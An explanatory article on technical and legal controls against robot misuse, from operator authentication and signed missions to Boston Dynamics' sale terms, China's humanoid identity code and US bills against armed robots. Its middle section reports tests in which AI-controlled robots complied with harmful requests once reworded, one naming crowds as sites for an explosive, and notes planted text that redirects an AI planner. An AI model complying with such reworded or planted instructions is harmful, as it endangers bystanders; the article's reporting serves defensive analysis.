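# Limiting the misuse of robots: operator authentication, remote shutdown, tamper-evident logs, and location and task limits

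## What counts as misuse of a robot, and where a limit can be placed

Controls on robot misuse are technical measures that make it harder to do harm with a robot, stop the robot once harm has begun, or help investigators find out who was responsible. They include checks on who is giving the orders, remote stop commands, operating logs that reveal tampering, and limits on where a robot goes and what it does. Phones and cars already have versions of most of these controls. Unlike a phone, a robot can carry, push, cut and open doors, so its misuse can physically injure someone. The drawback of these controls is that a mechanism that lets a manufacturer or government stop a criminal's robot also lets them stop anyone else's. The central dispute is over how much of that power people other than the owner should have.

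An embodied AI system is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world under the direction of AI software. Humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and many drones fit this description. Such machines existed before the term, which Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, call partly a marketing technique for setting recent work apart from traditional robotics. "Robot" is the broader word. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) uses the "sense-think-act" definition, under which a robot takes in its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result, but notes that some scholars doubt a good legal definition exists. That definition covers even a drone that a human pilot steers from take-off to landing. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety research, distinguish embodied AI systems, which link learned perception and planning to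 physical action in a continuous loop, from robots, which may simply repeat a program. Much of the recorded misuse involves drones that need no AI planning, although much of the worry is about machines that plan for themselves.

### Misuse, accident and malfunction

Misuse means using a robot to do harm or break the law, whether the person responsible is the owner, an operator or an outsider. In an accident or a malfunction, nobody intends the harm. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes two such cases: a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control and damaged equipment during a test in July 2025, and a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its software misread the situation and pulled over instead of staying put. Better perception and more testing might have prevented these events, but they would not stop a person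 who wants a robot to hit someone.

Engineers usually divide the field into safety, which deals with random faults, and security, which deals with deliberate attacks. Feng and colleagues point out that the two overlap in robots (Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both): a false laser echo can cause the same collision whether an attacker or a chance reflection produced it. Misuse by an owner fits neither category well, because there is no fault for safety engineering to correct and no intruder for security to keep out. Alignment with human intent, one of the four properties by which Feng and colleagues define a safe embodied system, does not prevent misuse when the intent is criminal.

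Intent is also hard to judge from a robot's behaviour. *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035*, Hart's article for The Verge, reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, expects officers to find it increasingly difficult to tell intentional from accidental behaviour when robots do harm. A robot that knocks a patient over in a corridor looks much the same in both cases, because the difference lies in the orders somebody gave it.

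### Five people who could misuse a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital owns a delivery robot with a wheeled base, a locked compartment, one arm with a gripper, cameras and a microphone. It fetches medicines from the pharmacy, calls the lift, opens doors and sets trays down on the wards. Its operators, the people who give it orders, are nurses and porters using tablets. The robot's maker runs a cloud service that passes the orders on.

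An owner in possession of the robot has the most freedom to misuse it, because they hold the administrator's account, can open the casing and have plenty of time. Hospital managers could have the robot film a staff meeting. Someone who buys it second-hand could replace its software and send it through the doors of another building. An identity check would not stop these owners, since they are who they claim to be.

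An authorised operator can misuse somebody else's robot while using a genuine login. A hospital porter could order it to bring opioids from the pharmacy to the car park entrance, or to take its camera into a patient's bathroom. Because the login is valid, only the order itself shows the misuse.

Someone may steal a robot or the tablet that controls it, or borrow either without permission. This is easier when the robot works in a public place. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a review of humanoid security, call such robots "perimeter-less" because they work outside secured sites, where anybody can walk up to them. A visitor who picks up an unlocked tablet could send the hospital robot into a ward at night or park it across a fire exit.

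A remote intruder gets in through the network or the maker's cloud service, without coming near the building, and could then watch patients through the robot's cameras or drive it into somebody's path. The intruder may also be able to use a flaw in a shared service to get into every robot of the same model at once, which a thief cannot do.

A person can also misuse a robot by planting false instructions in what it sees or hears, which requires neither a login nor a network connection. An AI planner that reads signs and listens to speech may treat anyone's words as orders. For example, a printed notice beside the lift could cause a robot to deliver medicines to the wrong room. Perlo and colleagues warn that a prepared scene or text can lead such models to take dangerous actions that defences built only for images or only for language do not anticipate. Surve and colleagues drew on 89 studies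 and found that the interface between humans and robots was the least developed area of the field, with few validated defences.

### What people have done with drones and ground robots

Most of the evidence on robot misuse concerns drones. Europol's Innovation Lab published a report on robotics and unmanned systems on 8 December 2025. According to the summary in Riehle (2026), *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, the report treats 2022 as the turning point, when organised crime began using unmanned systems across all domains. Criminal use of aerial drones began earlier. *We must match drone and robot tech*, in the Irish Examiner, quotes Europol's researchers as dating the first reports of it to around 2010, and the first known criminal use of underwater drones to 2022.

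A US indictment unsealed on 24 June 2026 accuses twelve people of conspiring to fly contraband into ten federal prisons. KSYL's *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme involved six drones and at least 38 drops, starting in September 2023. Some of the accused were prisoners who allegedly scheduled deliveries by mobile phone. SecurityInfoWatch's *Drone Contraband Delivery at South Carolina Prison Leads to Federal Sentence* (November 2026) reports that a man was sentenced in another case for trying to smuggle contraband into a prison by drone. Neither case depends on AI, because a prison drop takes a pilot, a payload and a route.

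Airport incidents are weaker evidence, because a sighting is enough to disrupt an airport. Euronews' fact-checkers, cited by the Irish Examiner, found that drones disrupted European airports four times as often in November 2025 as in January 2024. Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats* quotes a caution from Europol's researchers that reports of unidentified objects can mobilise large resources even when later analysis points to ordinary aircraft.

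Very little misuse of ground robots has been documented. One case comes from Cologne, on the night of 10 to 11 October 2026. Police said that a robot controlled by two young men touched a 16-year-old girl's buttocks and made thrusting movements toward her, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). The two allegedly filmed the scene and streamed it with commentary. Officers seized the robot, which is about 120 centimetres tall, and both men's phones. The suspected owner is 16 and his companion is 19. As of 13 October, they were suspects but had not been charged. A police spokesman called the case "new territory for us". Investigators were still examining whether somebody had programmed the movements in advance or was steering the robot live.

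There is more evidence that robots can be taken over remotely than that criminals have done it. In 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid. Researchers do find flaws in robots on sale, such as the same built-in password on every Yarbo robot mower in Clubic's *Tondeuse robot piratée* (2026), but a flaw reported by a researcher is not yet misuse. Europol's report describes a scenario for 2035 in which hijacked care robots spy on families in homes and hospitals. Martim Brandão, a roboticist at King's College London, told The Verge that surveillance and blackmail through hacked home robots are plausible and that similar incidents have already occurred. He was less confident about other predictions, such as terrorist attacks with scavenged drones, and knew of no evidence for them. He worried more about police and intelligence agencies exploiting weaknesses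 in robots than about terrorists doing so.

This evidence is not enough to estimate a rate of misuse, and the one case in Cologne does not show how often employees, thieves or intruders misuse ground robots. Europol recommended that European forces develop a structured way to share information on the criminal use of unmanned systems, including forensic data, which suggests that they lacked one in late 2025. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most deal with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. In Cologne and in the prison cases, the people accused apparently had possession of the machines, so a check that keeps strangers out would probably not have stopped them.

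### One order, from the tablet to the motors

Suppose a nurse types "Bring the tray of medicines from the pharmacy to ward 4" into a tablet. The order passes through six layers before it reaches the robot's wheels, and a limit could be placed at each.

The first limit can be placed on the operator's device, a tablet that requires a password, a badge or a fingerprint. This is authentication, checking that a person or device is who or what it claims to be. The order then goes to the cloud service, which handles authorisation, deciding what this nurse may make the robot do. The service can issue the order as a signed mission, a digitally signed order that names the robot and the actions, objects, places and times allowed. Remote shutdown usually starts at the cloud service too, when somebody elsewhere sends a stop command or withholds a permission that the robot needs. An expiring permit, for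 example, lasts a short time, and the robot stops if nobody renews it.

Next, the AI planner turns the sentence and the camera images into steps: drive to the pharmacy, grip the tray, call the lift. Developers build guardrails into such models so that they refuse harmful requests, but these refusals are a weak barrier. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which AI-controlled robots rejected a blunt command to hit a person but complied with hazardous requests after researchers reworded them. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as places to put an explosive device. Planted instructions also enter at the planner, so they bypass the login checks on the tablet and the cloud service.

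The action interface sits below the planner. It is the list of commands the planner can use to move the robot, such as go to a point, open a door or close the gripper. Engineers can put a safety gate here, a check separate from the planner that every action must pass before the motors move. The gate can enforce a geofence, a boundary on a map that the software stops the robot from crossing or warns about crossing. It can also enforce a task restriction, a limit on the actions, tools, loads or jobs the robot will accept. Barez argues for safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", including zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

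The motor controller then turns each command into electric currents. It can cap speed and force, but it has no information about purpose. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. An emergency stop can cut power to the motors. Whether that is wise depends on the robot's safe state, the condition that endangers people least when it stops. A wheeled cart can simply halt, but a humanoid without power may fall on someone.

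Choosing where to place a limit therefore trades off access to information against resistance to tampering. The cloud service has a record that the cargo is morphine and the destination is a car park, but an intruder may have taken the service over. The motor controller receives only angles and forces, but clever wording cannot change its limits. Surve and colleagues note that the control loops for walking and gripping often run faster than 10 milliseconds, and that a security check that misses the deadline can only help reconstruct the incident afterwards. A robot can check each mission with a distant server, but doing so for each movement of the wrist would take too long.

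Other writers divide the robot differently, Feng and colleagues into four layers and Surve and colleagues into seven. Surve and colleagues advise putting checks at the interfaces between layers to control who may communicate, what they may send and whether it is within safe bounds. This advice holds for any of these divisions. Each interface should also keep a record. A tamper-evident log is a record of operation in which an examiner can detect any later change or deletion, though the log may not prevent it. The tablet can supply the nurse's name, the planner its plan and the motor controller the actual movement. The Cologne investigators might have been able to learn from such a record whether anyone was steering.

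The table sorts the controls by what they mainly do to misuse, with the condition on which each depends.

| Control | Main effect | Works only if |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Prevents | The misuser has no valid login |
| Authorisation | Prevents | The harmful order falls outside what the login allows |
| Signed mission | Prevents | The signing key stays with its rightful holder |
| Geofence | Prevents | The robot's estimate of its own position is right |
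| Task restriction | Prevents | The harmful job differs visibly from a permitted one |
| Safety gate | Prevents | No command can reach the motors by another route |
| Remote shutdown | Stops | The signal, or the lack of one, takes effect on the robot |
| Expiring permit | Stops | The robot's clock and software are intact |
| Tamper-evident log | Traces | Someone keeps a copy or a check value outside the robot |

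These categories overlap. Remotely shutting down a stolen robot before the thief uses it prevents the harm, and a log may deter a porter who knows about it. Every control that prevents or stops misuse can also cause a false block, in which it refuses or interrupts a legitimate use. In the hospital, for example, an out-of-date map could halt a medicine round.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and secure start-up

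Several of these controls depend on cryptography. A cryptographic key is a long number that a computer uses to lock, unlock or sign data. A long secret key is impractical to guess because it has so many possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a 128-bit key. Anyone who has the key can do what it permits, and the robot cannot tell the rightful holder from a thief. Two devices may share one secret key, but a pair of keys is often more useful for robots. The holder keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key.

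A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or message. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a text of any length into 256 bits. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but if someone changes "ward 4" to "ward 5", about half the bits flip. There is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A digital signature combines a hash with a key pair. The cloud service hashes the nurse's order and signs the hash with its private key. The robot hashes the order it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. A match means that the order came from someone with the private key and that nobody has altered it since. The robot needs only the public key, so a thief who takes it apart won't find a key that can sign new orders. But a valid signature doesn't show that the order is a good one. If the porter's login covers the pharmacy,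 the order for opioids will have a valid signature. Yesterday's order also keeps its valid signature, which is one reason for a signed mission to name a time.

Secure start-up means that the robot runs only approved software. When the robot starts, a small program fixed in the chip runs first and checks the maker's signature on the next program. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system, the planner and the safety gate are running. A program that fails its check does not start. Without these checks, an owner or a thief could replace the safety gate with a version that lets everything through. Surve and colleagues report that humanoids mostly use unsigned firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware.

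A robot with secure start-up may still run approved software that has flaws, and a determined owner can replace the whole computer. Secure start-up also gives power to the key holder, the person or company with the key that can unlock, restrict or stop the robot, because the key holder decides which software is approved. If the maker holds the key, secure start-up blocks the owner's software as well as a thief's.

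## The case for limits that a maker or a state can enforce

Whoever holds the keys to a robot's software can restrict what everyone else does with it, including the owner. People who want the maker or the state to hold the keys first point out that controls set by the owner, such as a password, cannot restrain the owner.

Supporters of these limits also argue that courts act too slowly. A court can punish somebody after an injury or forbid further use of a robot, but a hearing takes weeks and a robot's arm can strike in less than a second. To prevent that blow, or the next one, somebody must be able to act on the machine itself. The maker is often the only party that can do this for every unit, because it writes the software, signs the updates and in many cases runs the cloud service that relays commands. Police have to find a robot before they can seize it, but its maker may be able to disable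 it remotely, or block one kind of misuse across a whole fleet with a single update.

Supporters also expect traceability to deter misuse, because someone who knows that investigators can trace a robot to its buyer has a reason not to use it for a crime.

Makers have a commercial interest in these limits, since one online video of an armed robot can frighten people away from every maker's robots. Robert Playter, chief executive of Boston Dynamics, argued in 2022 that society would accept the technology only if people could trust it. "That means we need policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing it," he said, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

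### The 2022 pledge against weapons

Playter was speaking about an open letter published in October 2022 by six robotics companies: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. They were reacting to a few people who had publicised homemade attempts to arm commercially available robots. In *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

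The pledge has large gaps. The companies said they did not object to the technologies governments already use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. They named no outside auditor, no penalty for a signatory that breaks the pledge and no date for the technical features. They warned that people could use robots to threaten, harm or intimidate others, but the pledge covers only weapons. It would not cover the groping in Cologne, because that robot apparently carried no weapon.

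A pledge also binds only the companies that sign it. The six signatories conceded that "our commitment alone is not enough to fully address these risks" and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. Their request supports state enforcement more strongly than the pledge supports self-regulation, because they would have to follow the rules themselves.

### What Boston Dynamics can do to a customer

Boston Dynamics had put similar bans into its contracts before the letter. In June 2020 it began selling Spot, its four-legged robot, online for just under $75,000, on condition that buyers did not arm it. Under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020; version of 11 December 2025), the buyer owns the hardware but only licenses the software. If the buyer intentionally uses Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, or as a weapon, the licence ends immediately and the company "may disable some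 or all Product functionality". The clause sets no notice period and requires no court order.

The same clause applies to illegal or "ultra-hazardous" purposes, to unstructured use in the home, and to non-academic use by a buyer who received an academic discount. The academic condition protects the seller's pricing, which suggests that a power that prevents injuries can easily serve other ends. Police forces and other public safety users in the United States must also publish a policy on how they will use Spot before the first delivery, and must enrol in a training course.

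Customers who rent the robot have even weaker rights. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the company keeps ownership and may inspect the robot on ten days' notice. If it has "credible information" that a customer intends to break the law, it can treat this as a breach of the lease and repossess the robot "with or without legal process". These terms let the company act quickly on a suspected intention, before anyone has been hurt.

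In 2020 Michael Perry, then a vice president of the company, described a fairly slow process for using these powers after a breach. NDTV reported that the company could cancel the warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the licence. Non-renewal would eventually deactivate the robot, so the licence works as an expiring permit.

Most of the known enforcement took place before the customer received a robot. In an early case, reported in the Daily Herald's *Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions*, Boston Dynamics turned down a customer who wanted Spot for a haunted house. Vice reported in 2021 that the company also checks buyers against the US government's list of people barred from receiving exports.

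In a project covered by Vice, the art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot robot and planned to let internet users steer it around a gallery. Boston Dynamics condemned the project, but the remedy it named was voiding the warranty. According to MSCHF's account in The Art Newspaper, the company had offered the group two more Spots for free if it removed the gun. MSCHF also claimed that every Spot has a "backdoor override". The Conversation reported that the event ended with the robot failing to work properly, but this does not prove that Boston Dynamics intervened.

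Semafor reported in May 2026 that Boston Dynamics had abandoned a sale of Spot to a firm that supplies police departments. Employees had objected to fitting the robot with flash-bang grenades, which they feared police would use against protesters. The company's ethics committee had already approved the deal, and a spokesperson said the terms of sale prohibited protest control and limited the robot to situations involving hostages or armed or barricaded suspects. The company still withdrew because the sale risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge".

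Some of the employees doubted that Boston Dynamics could control what police did with the robot after delivery. The company's standard terms let it disable a Spot that a customer uses as a weapon, but it refused the sale instead of relying on that power. In none of these episodes is Boston Dynamics confirmed to have switched off a robot it had sold, so they are better evidence for screening customers than for control after the sale.

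Screening also costs the seller money. Semafor noted that the decision cut off a new source of revenue, and a supplier that one maker turns away can try another. A law that applied to every maker would remove that disadvantage, which may be one reason Boston Dynamics supports legislation as well as setting its own conditions of sale.

### Rules for owners after a festival scare

Some researchers would put the duties on the owner and have the state enforce them. In early 2025, at a lantern festival in Taishan, China, a Unitree H1 humanoid approached spectators and lurched toward an older woman, almost hitting her with its head. Viewers argued online about whether the robot had attacked her or tripped. Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska of Edinburgh Napier University, writing in ScienceAlert, thought this argument missed the point. A person often controls robots of this kind, and in the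 two researchers' view "governments have put very little thought into the risks".

Drones come under aviation law, but Strathearn and Sobolewska knew of no specific laws for walking robots. They wrote that nothing in the UK prevented someone from taking a robot dog through a busy park or a humanoid to the pub. They proposed starting with a ban on operating a robot while drunk, on drugs or distracted by a phone. Governments could also restrict robots in confined spaces full of people, near fire or chemical hazards, and on roofs. Manufacturers would have to train operators, and monitoring systems could alert an operator whose attention drifts, as some lorries do for their drivers.

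These proposals resemble traffic law, and they would mostly reduce carelessness. Nobody has shown that anyone in Taishan meant harm. Still, a rule about where an owner may take a robot gives police grounds to step in before an assault, whatever the owner intends. To enforce the rule, an officer who finds a robot where it should not be needs a way to identify its owner, such as the number plates used on cars.

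### China's identity code for humanoids

In May 2026 a committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched a platform that tracks humanoid robots from production to recycling. Each robot receives a unique code as it leaves the factory, TechNode reported. Under the standard that came with the platform, the code has 29 characters, stays with the robot for life and must be impossible to change, according to *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (Zhou, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua.

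By 9 June 2026 the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots, covering over 200 models from more than 100 companies. MIIT counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models that July, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Perhaps half of the models therefore had coded robots within about a month of the launch.

The standard attaches duties to the code. Every humanoid sold or used in China must have an entry in the product information system. A repairer needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must then relink the code and retest the robot. Before a robot is recycled, somebody has to erase its stored data and cancel everything linked to it.

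Officials justify the scheme mainly by the need to assign blame. Xie Shaofeng, who heads the committee, argued that when a humanoid is involved in an accident, it is hard to tell without a trustworthy, real-time chain of data whether the user made a mistake or the product had a defect. One of Xie's deputies claimed more broadly that the scheme would make robots traceable at the source and controllable throughout their life cycles, make their risks preventable, and ensure that someone can be held responsible.

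The word "must" in this standard probably doesn't bind every producer, because under China's Standardization Law only mandatory national standards do, and this one came from the ministry's committee. It is spreading by agreement. Members of a group of 20 cities, including Beijing and Wuhan, and more than 30 leading humanoid companies have agreed to promote it, and Unitree has connected all its machines. The committee had prepared for the standard in February by releasing a cooperation initiative on robot identity alongside a general plan for humanoid standards, as Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) reported. In August, MIIT's draft guideline for a national system still listed unique identifiers and coding rules as things to standardise.

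Other Chinese rules from 2026 are finished but do not bind makers in the same way. In October the market regulator approved six national standards for humanoids. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) names one of them, on how robots perceive their surroundings. Its prefix, GB/T, marks it as a recommendation. On 30 November the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for robot research and development. They call for mechanisms that let people suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation, according to People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Such mechanisms come close to a stop control, but the guidelines are not a mandatory product standard.

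Binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026 MIIT published a proposal for nine mandatory national standards on humanoids. The notice, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to take up the projects at all. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, lists their subjects:

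- electrical safety
- mechanical safety
- chargers
- electromagnetic compatibility
- cryptography
- sensitive personal data
- data recording
- whole-machine management
- ethics

Chinese media have described the ethics standard in more detail than the others. Much of it concerns emotional dependence and privacy. For example, it would require robots to remind people that they are robots and to get a user's consent before intimate contact. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that the standard would also bind each robot to a unique code that nobody can alter. Stan adds that the code is meant to help trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible, and that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard.

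Even if the government approves all nine projects, the standards will take time. The Standardization Administration of China's notice about a different batch of mandatory standards, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), requires the responsible ministries to organise the drafting, consult and carry out a technical review after the plan is approved. A Chinese humanoid may well have a code, but no rule yet makes the code compulsory everywhere.

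### Bills against armed robots

American state legislators have proposed narrower rules with heavier penalties. The bill that has gone furthest is Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025). The version filed in the House in January 2025 would make it a crime to manufacture, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot with a weapon mounted on it. Its definition of "robotic device" includes drones. A first offence would carry up to five years in state prison, and a fourth would carry ten to fifteen years. Using even an unarmed robot to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain someone would be a separate crime, with up to two and a half years in a house of correction for a first offence. The bill would also allow victims to sue.

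The bill exempts the US military, the National Guard and defence contractors working within their contracts. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life is in imminent danger. They would need a warrant to send a robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to go, and would have to report each use.

Industry and civil liberties groups both support the proposal, an unusual combination. The ACLU of Massachusetts said it would protect the public and bring predictability to a new market. Kelly Peterson, a lawyer at Boston Dynamics, told legislators in July 2025 about people "mounting machine guns to robot dogs and selling flamethrower-equipped robots" (Wessling, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*, 2025). A later version, H.5444, passed the House by 155 to 1. In July 2026 it was before the Senate Committee on Ways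 and Means, with the formal session due to end on 31 July, according to an analysis by the law firm Mintz, *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026).

The bill as filed relies on the threat of prison and does not require makers to build in a lock, a log or a remote stop. It therefore supports the argument from deterrence but does not address speed. Its only provision on engineering is a waiver for people who develop or test technology to detect or prevent unauthorised weapons on robots.

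California came close to banning weaponized robots in 2024. The Assembly passed the bill 71 to 0, and a California Senate committee's analysis listed no known opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Calif. Governor Vetoes Bill Prohibiting Weaponizing Police Drones, Robots* reported that he supported the aim but objected that the ban would also stop police from using robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed, barricaded suspects. Boston Dynamics gave up a sale in 2026 over much the same use. People who support limits on robots can therefore disagree about whether a given use is misuse, and whoever controls the limit will decide for everyone else.

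A narrower California bill exempted government personnel, academic researchers and film productions that use blank-firing weapons. It lapsed in February 2026, according to BillTrack50. New York legislators introduced matching bills in both chambers in January 2025, including New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes stricter proposals in two other states. A Montana bill would also forbid police to arm robots, and a Rhode Island bill would keep police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, even unarmed ones. Neither had passed when the article appeared.

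### From the machine to the person

A ban works only if police can find the person who broke it, but an identity code identifies only the machine. In Cologne the police already had the robot and two suspects, and a 29-character code would not have shown whether anyone was steering it live. A code helps more when a robot is found without its user, for instance after a burglary. Investigators can then trace the maker and perhaps the first buyer, but they may not find the user if the robot was stolen or resold without a record. If a porter misused the hospital's delivery robot, its code would identify the hospital but not the porter. China narrows this gap for drones by requiring real-name activation, which links a machine to a person.

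Most of these rules were also written with faults and liability in mind, but they have to work under different conditions when someone misuses a robot deliberately. Xie's example is a dispute over whether a user or a product was to blame. Of the nine proposed standards, those on electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers and electromagnetic compatibility deal mainly with faults. When a product fails, the owner usually wants to preserve the evidence, because it may support a claim against the maker, but a criminal has good reason to remove the robot's code or replace it with one copied from another robot. The Chinese standard calls for a code that nobody can change, but it offers no protection until a maker builds hardware that meets this requirement.

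The register also leaves out drones, which account for most recorded misuse, and most robot dogs, because MIIT's draft guideline defines humanoids by their human-like form and capabilities. A person who builds a machine from parts is unlikely to register it. It is unknown whether registration deters anyone else, and too few cases of ground robot misuse have been documented for anyone to measure a decline yet.

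Defenders of the scheme can reply that every other control depends on tracing, so a code is useful even though it stops nobody by itself. A remote stop command needs an address, or it will stop the wrong robot. To withdraw an expiring permit, the issuer must know which machine has it, and whoever signs a mission must specify which robot may carry it out. A log proves little unless an examiner can show that it came from the machine that did the harm.

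Remote controls and records depend on identifying each robot. Limits built into the robot, such as a cap on the force of an arm or a password on a tablet, work just as well on an unregistered machine. Even a remote stop does not require a national register, because a maker can address its own robots by a private serial number. The case for giving each robot an identifier is therefore stronger than the case for giving the state a list of them. The list's particular advantage is that police could look up a robot from any maker, and it would be most useful to them if it also recorded who has the robot now.

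## The case for leaving control with the owner

People who want owners to keep control can often accept a code that identifies a robot, because the code does not stop anyone from using it. They object to a maker or a government having the power to switch off, restrict or reprogram somebody else's machine. They need not object to the controls themselves, since an owner can run them. A hospital, for example, can set its own passwords, keep its own logs and draw its own geofence around the wards.

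### The person who uses a tool answers for it

Someone who hits a neighbour with a hammer is responsible for the injury, and the hammer's maker is not. Supporters of owner control see a robot as a more complicated tool. They argue that the law should punish people who misuse robots, and that makers should not control how everyone else uses them. DJI, the largest drone maker, appealed to this principle in January 2025, when it replaced its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings and said that the operator bears final responsibility.

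Repair advocates base their case on ownership, as in the slogan of iFixit, a company that publishes free repair guides: "If you can't fix it, you don't own it." The owner of a robot that accepts only the maker's parts and software depends on the maker's prices and on the maker staying in business. Among makers of other machines, some have locked out repairers and some have gone out of business.

The writer Cory Doctorow gave the argument a technical basis in a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*. Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes, so a maker that wants to forbid a few programs must install software that monitors and overrides the owner. A robot's computer is also general-purpose, and secure start-up is an example of such software when the maker holds the key.

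Security researchers also need access to robots, because the flaws they find can be fixed to protect other owners. US copyright law generally forbids people to break software locks, but an exemption that the government reconsiders every three years allows it for good-faith security research. FindLaw describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, accidentally found a way into the cameras and maps of 7,000 DJI robot vacuums besides his own, and reported it. Owners who cannot examine their machines are less likely to find such flaws, and criminals who find them have no reason to report them.

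Hobbyists and university laboratories also routinely replace a robot's software, because testing a new way of walking or gripping means overriding the maker's controller. Makers sometimes restrict this for reasons other than safety. Unitree has sold its Go2 robot dog in cheaper versions without official programming access and in a more expensive education version with it. This restriction separates customers by how much they will pay, much as Boston Dynamics' condition on academic discounts does.

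A maker also knows less than the owner about what is going on. Suppose the hospital's robot heads for the car park with morphine on board. Someone could be stealing the drug, or a nurse could be supplying an ambulance crew during an evacuation. The ward sister can find out by asking, but the maker sees only the robot's location and a cargo label. The maker will also tend to forbid too much, because a video of its robot hurting someone would damage its sales everywhere, while the hospital suffers most of the harm when a legitimate task is blocked.

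The ownership argument is weakest where a robot can harm bystanders. The girl in Cologne did not buy the robot, agree to its terms of sale or choose to be near it. Punishing its operators later would not undo what happened to her, and a suspected owner aged 16 may have little money to pay damages. Car owners may modify an engine and race it on a private track, but on a public road they need working brakes, number plates and, in most countries, insurance. Robots could be treated the same way, with few restrictions in a workshop and stricter conditions in a corridor full of patients. Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims without giving anyone the power to shut a robot down remotely.

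The argument also covers only owners and their lawful uses. It doesn't apply to a porter who misuses the hospital's robot or to a thief. A limit that blocked only crimes would take away no freedom that the owner is entitled to, so the argument's strength depends largely on how much lawful use a real limit would also block.

### A remote command is also a target

Anyone who gains access to a system for commanding robots remotely can use it. *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Ronald Rivest and Bruce Schneier, made this argument about encrypted messages, which governments wanted police to be able to read. The paper argued that such special access makes systems more complex, which leads to flaws, and concentrates keys in places that attackers will then try to reach.

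If each hospital holds the stop key for its own robots, an intruder who steals one key can halt medicine rounds only at that hospital, whereas a maker's key that works on every unit would let the intruder halt them all at once. Makers have already sold robots that share a single built-in key or password. Control over software updates is more dangerous, because whoever has it can change what the robots do as well as stop them. A government could also get this power without hacking, by ordering a maker in its territory to use it.

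### The US listing of foreign robots

The United States government has acted on a version of this fear. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as a national security risk. On the same day it added power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The FCC (2026) concluded that the law required it to list the equipment after a panel of executive agencies convened by the White House sent its findings on 27 July.

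The panel listed robots for two reasons: dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy and national security, and connected robots put critical infrastructure at risk of cyberattack. It wrote that hostile actors could use the data robots collect to watch Americans, to help foreign intelligence services, or to "remotely commandeer the robots". In the same notice, the panel warned that foreign firms might be able to turn off inverters. It thus treated remote shutdown as a threat when a foreign company controls it, although supporters of enforceable limits propose it as a safeguard.

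K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) summarises three security failures that the panel cited. One was the flaw that Azdoufal found in early 2026. Another, from September 2025 and reportedly affecting Unitree's fleets, let an attacker take over a robot and scan for others nearby, so an infection might spread between robots. The third was an April 2025 report of a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign robot dogs, which gave remote access to the camera and full control. These cases show that remote takeover is possible, but none involved an injury, as the law firm describes them.

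The listing covers far more than humanoids and robot dogs. According to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a device falls under it if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is a mobile machine that moves on the ground
- it works at a distance from its human operator, on commands or sensor data
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station
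- it has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, movement, data collection or remote command

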